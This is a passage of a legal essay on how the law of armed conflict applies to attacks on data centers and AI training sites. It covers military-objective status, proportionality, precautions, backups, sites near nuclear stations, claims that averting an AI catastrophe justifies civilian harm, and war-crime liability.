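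A data center that is a military objective because of a signed contract to supply an army with a model could lose that status before the attack. If the army cancels the contract but the company finishes the model for other customers, the site is civilian again, even if the army might want the model later. The attacker would also have to distinguish such a contract from an ordinary subscription to the company's products.

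The commercial laboratory stays civilian even if its founder predicts that the model will lead to superintelligence and the government has a general power to requisition it. It would lose that status if the government ordered the company to hand over the cluster and gave it to the army, or if the army committed to using the model in the war. A foreign government that feared such an order could prepare a response, but could not lawfully bomb the laboratory before the order was given.

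The secret training run is the hardest to classify because its operator may be working for an army or may be a company hiding from inspectors, competitors or thieves. Breaking a treaty does not make a building a military objective, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that it is civilian. If inspectors found that military officers were directing the work, the run would be classified with the state weapons program.

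A treaty that allowed other members to destroy the site would not make it a military objective. If the host government still consented when the foreign forces came, they would not be at war with it and would not need to call the building a military objective. If it had withdrawn its consent and tried to stop them, the strike would begin an armed conflict, in which a data center that served no army would be a civilian object. Under a treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares drafted, a breach of the training limit would therefore not be enough to make a commercial data center a lawful target.

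## Civilian harm: proportionality and precautions

Even if a data center is a military objective, the rules on proportionality and precautions limit the harm an attacker may do to civilians. Both rules are harder to apply to a data center than to a tank factory, because most of the civilians harmed would be elsewhere.

### The rule, word by word

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete ...". *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the customary rule in the same terms and finds that it also applies in civil wars. Because the rule is customary, it also binds states that never joined the Protocol.

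- **Incidental.** The attacker must be aiming at a military objective. If it bombs a shared data center in order to stop the banks, the harm to the banks is no longer incidental.
- **Expected.** Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, takes this to mean reasonably foreseeable. What matters is the information reasonably available to the commander beforehand, so a strike that hurts nobody by luck can still break the rule.
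- **Concrete and direct.** The advantage must be substantial and fairly close in time. The British military manual excludes "some pious hope" that the attack might help in the long run. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal argued that an attacker must also discount the target's value by the chance that the attack will fail.
- **Military.** Political, economic and psychological gains do not count.
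- **Excessive.** The Protocol does not define this word, and most disputes are about it.

In 2007 Wright, who was preparing to deploy to Iraq, asked a panel of three specialists whether there was any consensus on what civilian harm is excessive. The panelists came from the Israeli military, the ICRC and American academia. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was unreasonable.

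Proportionality has no numerical ratio because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Nobody can say how many civilian lives a week without enemy artillery is worth, and the answer would differ between an offensive and a lull. Israel's military manual accepts that no set formula exists and calls proportionality a question of degree. Commanders sometimes set numerical limits, but as a matter of policy. Gillard notes that NATO allowed for no expected civilian casualties in its Libyan air campaign, which was stricter than the law and so does not show what the law permits.

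Gillard calls "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard, and extreme cases support this. During the siege of Sarajevo, shells hit a football tournament attended by about 200 people, including many children and a significant number of soldiers. The trial judges in the case of General Galić found that anyone would have expected excessive civilian harm. In less clear cases, the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol advises that the interests of civilians should prevail when a commander hesitates.

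Attackers also have to decide how much of an operation to assess as a single attack. Several NATO states declared that they assess the military advantage expected from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. Suppose an army runs its targeting software in three data centers, any of which can do the work alone. Bombing one would achieve little, but a coordinated raid on all three could shut the software down. The attacker may assess the raid as one attack, but must then count the civilian harm at all three sites. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's account of a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, notes that others have stressed that the attack must remain a finite operation and cannot expand into the whole war.

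### Harm to people near the building

**Staff.** Data centers employ few people, but some are on site at all hours. The technicians are civilians even if an army rents part of the building. The US Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* held that harm to civilians who knowingly worked in military objectives, such as munitions factories, would not make an attack unlawful. After criticism in Just Security and elsewhere, the department dropped this position in December 2016, and commanders must now count such workers. The experts in Quebec agreed that an attacker has to count the workers even in a weapons factory.

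Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might claim that employees who refine AI models used to identify targets are taking a direct part in hostilities, and attack them on that ground. That claim would be much weaker against a technician who replaces broken disks for all of a data center's tenants.

An attacker that sets a building on fire can foresee that firefighters will come, so it must include the risk to them when it assesses proportionality. If it then fires again to hit them, it is attacking civilians directly, which is prohibited whatever the military advantage.

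Data centers store diesel for backup generators, and many have large banks of batteries, which can also burn. The British manual gives the example of a bomb on a military fuel depot that sends burning fuel into a residential area, and the same reasoning applies to a data center's tanks. Gillard argues that injury includes disease, so the attacker should count neighbors who fall ill from the smoke. She sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm either, though it is hard to identify and quantify.

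### Harm at a distance

When states negotiated the Protocol, they rejected attempts to limit the rule to harm in the immediate vicinity of the target. Most governments that have addressed the question accept that foreseeable indirect harm counts too. An American naval handbook illustrates this with a power plant that supplies both a military headquarters and a hospital. If hospital records or an ambulance dispatch system go offline with the data center and a patient dies, that death counts in the proportionality assessment just as a technician's does.

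Inconvenience to civilians does not count as harm in the proportionality assessment. Klonowska and Schmitt report in Just Security that lawyers agree on this, and they apply the rule to the people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts after Iran's strikes. The attacker would not have to count that outage unless it had physical consequences such as severe hunger. Much therefore depends on how long an outage lasts. An hour without card payments is an inconvenience, but three weeks in a city where few people carry cash could leave some residents without food or medicine.

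Economic loss is more contested. Most of the experts in Quebec would count a loss that the attacker could link to the destruction of a particular object, such as a shop that supports a family. Some would not count future earnings, and the experts broadly agreed that a general fall in business does not count. By that reasoning, the destruction of a small company's servers should weigh more if the company cannot operate without them, but a nationwide slump in online shopping should not count.

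The hardest case is a civilian system that is undamaged but no longer works, such as a distant city's bus network whose software ran in the bombed building. Klonowska and Schmitt consider it unsettled whether this ever counts as harm under the proportionality rule.

Governments have mostly addressed the related question of whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it counts as an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 24 states had mentioned the concept of attack in their published positions. Twelve accept, in some form, that disabling a system can be enough. Six require physical harm, and the other six have not taken a side. A government that regards disabling a system as an attack has good reason to regard it as harm when it happens incidentally, though logic does not require it to.

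In a 2021 article for Articles of War, Schmitt proposes a partial solution to the problem. He denies that losing the use of a structure is damage, but accepts that how a structure is used can affect how much weight damage to it carries. On this approach, destroying a civilian server used to dispatch ambulances counts for more than destroying an identical one used to host video games.

**Foreseeability.** An attacker must count only the civilian harm it can foresee. Cloud companies keep their customers' identities secret, which Klonowska and Schmitt regard as a serious difficulty. But a commander who is about to bomb a large commercial cloud site can foresee that some essential services probably run there, even without knowing which ones, and so cannot assume there will be no harm. Moffet and Travers note that a 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg knocked out more than 3.6 million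 web pages, and the 2026 outages in the Gulf and Russia have made such disruption even easier to predict.

Companies can also tell potential attackers what civilian harm a strike would cause, as Hickey and colleagues advise. An attacker must take account of this information and could not then claim ignorance of the harm.

Sedlák and Turaj (2026), in *The Legal Limits of Urban Infrastructure Bombardment*, explain that commanders must assess proportionality separately for each attack, but have to consider how earlier damage affects the consequences of a new strike. For example, when Ukraine hit a third Yandex data center, the company had fewer places left to move its customers than when Ukraine hit the first.

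### Whether data is an "object"

Bombing a civilian server counts as damage to a civilian object, but the loss of the data on it counts as additional damage only if data is also an object.

The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual* is that data is not an "object" under the law of armed conflict. This view relies on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Schmitt adds that deleting data may weaken the enemy with fewer deaths than bombing would, and that governments are unlikely to accept a reading that takes this option away.

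*Military Objectives 2.0* (Mačák, 2015) argues that data is an object because people can alter and destroy it. *Protection of Data in Armed Conflict* (Geiß and Lahmann, 2021) sets out the other arguments for this view. The commentary predates the digital age, and its drafters wanted to separate things from abstractions such as civilian morale. Data is more like a thing, since an army can target and destroy it. The Protocol is also meant to protect civilians, and it would be strange to forbid armies to burn a country's paper tax records but let them freely erase the digital ones.

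Biggio and Kastelic count seven governments that treat data as an object, two that do not (Israel and Denmark) and two that want further study. The majority is small and most states have not expressed a view, so it is too early to call either position customary law.

Some data is protected regardless of this dispute. Geiß and Lahmann report general agreement that the special protection of medical services covers patient records, so an army may not target those records even if nobody is hurt. Denmark accepts that erasing data can be an attack if it would foreseeably harm people or physical objects, for example if false readings at a water plant would poison a city.

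The dispute over whether lost data counts as civilian harm matters less for a bombing than for a hack, because any civilian machines destroyed count anyway. On Schmitt's reasoning, a server that holds the only copy of a land registry can weigh more in the proportionality assessment than an empty one.

### Civilian servers in a shared building

When an army's use of one hall makes a whole data center a military objective, the ICRC would still count damage to the other tenants' parts in the proportionality assessment, but the United States and Israel would not. Both views include harm to the data center's staff, its neighbors and the patients of a hospital whose records go offline.

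The disagreement could depend on whether a server is part of the building or a movable object inside it. Israel counts civilian belongings inside a building, such as furniture, when assessing proportionality. Klonowska and Schmitt treat servers as part of the building because they are probably fixed in place and networked. But a bank that rents floor space and installs its own machines could argue that they are its movable property. If data is also a separate object, the bank's records might count as belongings even if its servers do not. No government seems to have addressed this publicly.

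Most of the experts in Quebec supported the ICRC's approach. They discussed a one-room building where forty displaced people shelter and one soldier hides weapons and sometimes sleeps. Most thought the building's civilian use could make an attack on it disproportionate. One participant replied that it was hard to imagine, in practice, a worthwhile attack being disproportionate only because of damage to the target itself.

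Denmark takes the American view of the law but tells its forces to count the civilian share when it is of "particular and direct importance" to protected people. A commander following that policy would probably count the servers of an ambulance service but not those of an online shop.

The ICRC's approach protects shared data centers better, though Schmitt's objection that it does not fit the text is strong. Both sides agree that foreseeable deaths and injuries count, so the choice between them will rarely change the outcome when an attack is likely to kill many people.

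### Backups

Copies of data and software at other sites reduce both the civilian harm from a strike and its military value. Few patients are in danger if a hospital group can switch to a second site within minutes, but the attacker gains almost nothing if the army can do the same with its targeting software. Klonowska and Schmitt would therefore take these copies into account when weighing proportionality, even if the site is still a military objective.

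Backups may reduce the military advantage of a strike more than they reduce the harm to civilians. An army that expects attacks will usually pay to keep copies of its data in distant cities, whereas a small clinic may have none. After the fire at OVHcloud's Strasbourg data center, some customers discovered that their backups had been on the same site as the originals. A strike on a shared building could therefore interrupt the army's work for an hour but permanently destroy the clinic's records.

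Backups in the same region can also fail together. Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War* that the March strikes impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region at once. Customers who had spread their systems across zones to survive the loss of one could still have lost service. An attacker that plans to hit several zones in a region on the same night cannot assume that civilian backups there will work.

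### Precautions by the attacker

Article 57 of the Protocol, which largely restates customary law, requires an attacker to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate. The attacker must do only what is feasible and need not give up its military advantage to spare civilians. But if a method less harmful to civilians would achieve the same result, using a more harmful one is unlawful even when the harm would not be excessive.

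An attacker could reduce civilian harm by striking at night, when fewer people are in the offices. If it knows the tenants' routines, it could also strike just after civilian systems finish their nightly backup.

**Warning.** An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Israel gave people in Gaza's al-Jalaa tower an hour to leave before destroying it in 2021. An hour would let the staff of a data center escape, but it might also let the defending army move its software elsewhere, and the attacker could then argue that a warning would defeat the attack. Ten minutes might be enough to empty a lightly staffed building but not to move a large system.

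Klonowska and Schmitt write that, under the ICRC's approach, an attacker that knows which hall the army uses and can hit it alone must do so. On the American view, that duty comes from the people in the other halls, not the halls themselves. Which precautions are feasible also changes with technology. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, aircraft flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses, which made it harder to see what they were hitting. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor largely accepted this practice, but Sedlák and Turaj doubt that the same excuse would be accepted with today's sensors.

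An attacker can stop the servers by cutting their electricity, which may avoid a fire and leave the civilian data intact. The attacker would also have to destroy the backup generators or wait for them to run out of fuel. In 1999 NATO used bombs that scattered carbon fibers over Serbian power equipment to short-circuit it, but by early May its strikes on the grid had cut power to about 70 percent of Serbia and affected hospitals and water systems. Hitting a substation is a precaution if it serves only the data center, but may do more harm than bombing the building if it also serves a city.

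A cyber operation that locks the army out of its servers might achieve the attacker's aim without killing anyone. Biggio and Kastelic argue that if data counts as an object, the Protocol may oblige an attacker to target only the military data, provided this offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. The malware must be selective, because wiping every tenant's files would be indiscriminate.

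Their scenarios also show that, under some governments' definition of an attack, fewer rules apply to less destructive operations. An army plans to use malware against the controls of a power grid that feeds two data centers, one running military simulations and the other holding social security data. If the army expects the malware to cause fires, every government would call this an attack, and all the targeting rules apply. If it expects only an outage and deleted files, governments that require physical harm would not call it an attack. On their view, proportionality would not apply, and the army would have only a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

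### Precautions by the host state and the company

The state under attack has duties too. It must take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, and for data centers this mainly means keeping military work away from civilian work. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this:

1. The army can avoid commercial sites altogether. South Korea has a separate Defense Integrated Data Center, so North Korean cyberattacks on it did not affect civilian services.
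2. It can use a commercial provider but keep its work in physically separate facilities. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon.
3. If it has to share buildings, it can at least avoid those that hold health or banking data.

Moffet and Travers would require physical separation of military and civilian infrastructure. They compare an army that runs its targeting software on a hospital's cloud to a state that puts a munitions factory in a residential area, and they ask whether such an army is using civilians as a "digital shield". The comparison is a fair warning, but the ban on human shields applies only when a party intends to use civilians for protection, and most armies rent cloud space because it is convenient and powerful. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz more cautiously told The Intercept that sharing infrastructure could itself raise legal concerns if it makes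 a strike more likely or the foreseeable harm worse.

The main objection to separating military and civilian workloads is that it may not be feasible. Israel maintains that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that government data centers cannot. Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies label military workloads or route them through separate infrastructure, but concede that many companies cannot currently do this, especially when a government buys the standard product. The duty to take precautions binds states, not companies, so a government that wants separation would have to write it into its contracts or its laws.

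If the defender neglects these duties, the attacker must still respect its own. It must include expected harm to the hospital's patients in its proportionality assessment, even if the defending army should not have rented the hall next to the hospital's servers.

### Data centers beside nuclear power stations

AI companies want large amounts of steady electricity, and some have built data centers next to nuclear reactors to get it. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In Russia, the state nuclear company runs a large data center next to the Kalinin station, northwest of Moscow.

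Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids parties to attack a nuclear power station, even if it is a military objective, if the attack may release radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. The same rule applies to any other military objective at or near the station, which would include a data center that an army uses. The protection ends only if the objective gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, the attacker must follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

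Bombing a data center could endanger a nuclear reactor that shares its switchyard, even if no bomb hits the reactor. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel after it shuts down, and destroying the switchyard could cut off its outside supply and leave it dependent on its own generators.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I binds Ukraine and Russia as a treaty rule, but it would not bind Iran in an attack on the Pennsylvania campus. The United States does not accept it as customary law, and the ICRC finds only a customary duty to take particular care when attacking nuclear stations or targets near them. An attacker would still have to count the risk of a radiation release as expected harm, which could outweigh almost any advantage from destroying computers. Parties to the Protocol must also try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear stations, and renting space for an army in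 the Kalinin data center would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

### Whether preventing a catastrophe can outweigh almost any harm

Some people believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone. If they are right, even thousands of deaths from bombing a data center seem small beside the deaths the attack might prevent.

The closest judicial discussion is the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which left open whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The Court did not say that survival changes the proportionality rule.

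Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who dissented because she thought the Court should have answered the question, came closer to saying so. She reasoned that only an equally grave military advantage could justify enormous expected civilian casualties. That advantage would have to concern the survival of the state or the prevention of vast suffering among its people, and there would have to be no other way to eliminate the target. On her approach, no level of harm is automatically excessive.

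Other judges resisted giving survival that role. Judge Abdul Koroma, also dissenting, complained that the Court had invented the concept of state survival. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president, wrote in a declaration that even a state fighting for its survival must obey the basic rules of humanitarian law. He thought it foolhardy to place the survival of one state above that of humanity. He was arguing for keeping the rules in extreme cases, although advocates of strikes on AI projects could claim his support because they want to save humanity.

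The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that incidental losses should never be extensive, however important the military advantage. Many military lawyers disagree, because the Protocol forbids only *excessive* harm, and extensive harm may not be excessive if the advantage is great enough. They seem right about the wording. Under the existing rule, then, very high stakes could justify very heavy losses.

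The chance of preventing an AI disaster would not justify bombing most training runs. The benefit must be military, and preventing an accident that threatens everyone is not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. The advantage must also be concrete and direct, which the *Tallinn Manual* interprets as excluding speculation. A tiny chance of an immense disaster is speculative, even if the expected number of deaths is large. A government also cannot rely on military necessity, which overrides a rule of armed conflict only where the rule itself allows it.

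An attack could meet Higgins's test in a rarer case. Suppose a country at war has reliable intelligence that its enemy, as part of an invasion, will use an AI system to disable the country's nuclear forces within hours, and that the only way to stop this is to bomb the one building that runs the system. The advantage would be military, close and enormous, so heavy civilian losses might not be excessive.

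Governments may feel pressure to describe many wars as existential. Modirzadeh (2025) examines lawyers preparing for large wars between major powers who want to interpret the law so that it does not unduly restrict commanders in "a potentially existential war". She emphasizes that they try to narrow what the law demands rather than reject it. An AI race could encourage the same approach, because each side may sincerely believe its survival depends on winning.

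### One strike, counted both ways

In the earlier example of a four-building campus near a border, the defender's army runs its artillery targeting software in one hall of Building 2, and a hospital group keeps its records in the other halls. The attacker plans to bomb the building at night. It expects the army to be without the software for ten days because there is no copy elsewhere. All the numbers are invented.

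| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| 2 technicians and 1 firefighter die | Counts | Counts |
| 20 neighbors fall ill from smoke | Counts | Counts |
| 3 patients die because doctors cannot see their records | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
| 9,000 of the hospital group's servers burn | Does not count, unless they are movable belongings | Counts |
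| 50,000 patient files disappear, with no other copy | Disputed: depends on whether data is an object | Disputed: depends on whether data is an object |
| 200,000 people cannot book appointments for a week | Does not count | Does not count |

The attacker therefore expects six deaths on either view. During a major offensive, many commanders would probably accept six deaths for ten days without accurate enemy artillery. In a quiet month, when the guns rarely fire, the same six deaths might be excessive. On the ICRC's view, damage to the servers adds to the civilian harm, but it is unlikely to change the outcome.

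If the army has a copy in another city that will take over after six hours, the harm is the same but the attack brings almost no military advantage. Six deaths would then probably be excessive on both views, unless a decisive battle took place during those hours.

The views diverge if the attacker can avoid the deaths. Suppose it gives an hour's warning, the staff and neighbors leave, the firefighters stay back and the doctors print the records they need. The attacker expects to hurt nobody, and the army's copy will still take over after six hours. On the American view, almost no harm is left to weigh, so the strike can hardly be disproportionate. On the ICRC's view, the attacker would be destroying 9,000 hospital servers for a six-hour advantage, which looks excessive.

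In a last variation, there is no copy, and the attacker's hackers could lock the army out of its software for the same ten days without touching the hospital's files. Bombing the building would then be unlawful on either view, because the attacker would have rejected a feasible method that offered the same military advantage and spared six lives.

### When excessive harm is a crime

A state breaks the law if it launches an attack that it should have expected to be disproportionate. Convicting the commander is harder because, under the ICC's Rome Statute, the prosecutor must prove that the commander launched the attack intentionally and *knew* that it would cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Gillard stresses that these extra conditions apply only to the crime and do not relax the rule that binds states.

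The word "overall" may let a commander cite benefits elsewhere in the campaign. According to the court's Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, the advantage need not be close to the target in time or place. The ICRC maintained during the negotiations that the word did not change the existing law.

Additional Protocol I defines its own grave breaches, which parties must prosecute. A disproportionate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that the harm will be excessive and somebody dies or suffers serious injury. An operation that only erased civilian records could therefore be unlawful without being a grave breach. Biggio and Kastelic describe a disproportionate cyber operation as a grave breach, which is too broad.

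Prosecutions for disproportionate attacks are rare. The committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia found no sufficient basis for a criminal investigation, and noted that the principle is easier to state than to apply. The ICC's warrants over Russian strikes on Ukraine's electricity network are the most relevant modern example, since they concern infrastructure that millions of civilians depended on. The ICC would have trouble establishing jurisdiction over the strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites, because Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain are not members.

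Commanders who leave the civilian parts of a building out of the proportionality assessment do not necessarily reduce their legal risk. Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights points out in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that judges can infer from heavy civilian harm that civilians were the real target, as the appeals judges in Galić's case accepted. The ICC has also held that an attack on civilians remains a crime even if it served a military purpose. A commander who never weighed the harm would have no assessment to show the court.

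In the example of Building 2, an attack expected to kill six civilians and deprive the enemy of its targeting software for ten days would almost certainly not be a crime, even if some judges considered the deaths excessive. The risk of conviction would be much greater for a commander who knew that the army's copy of the software would take over after six hours and that the patients' records existed nowhere else.
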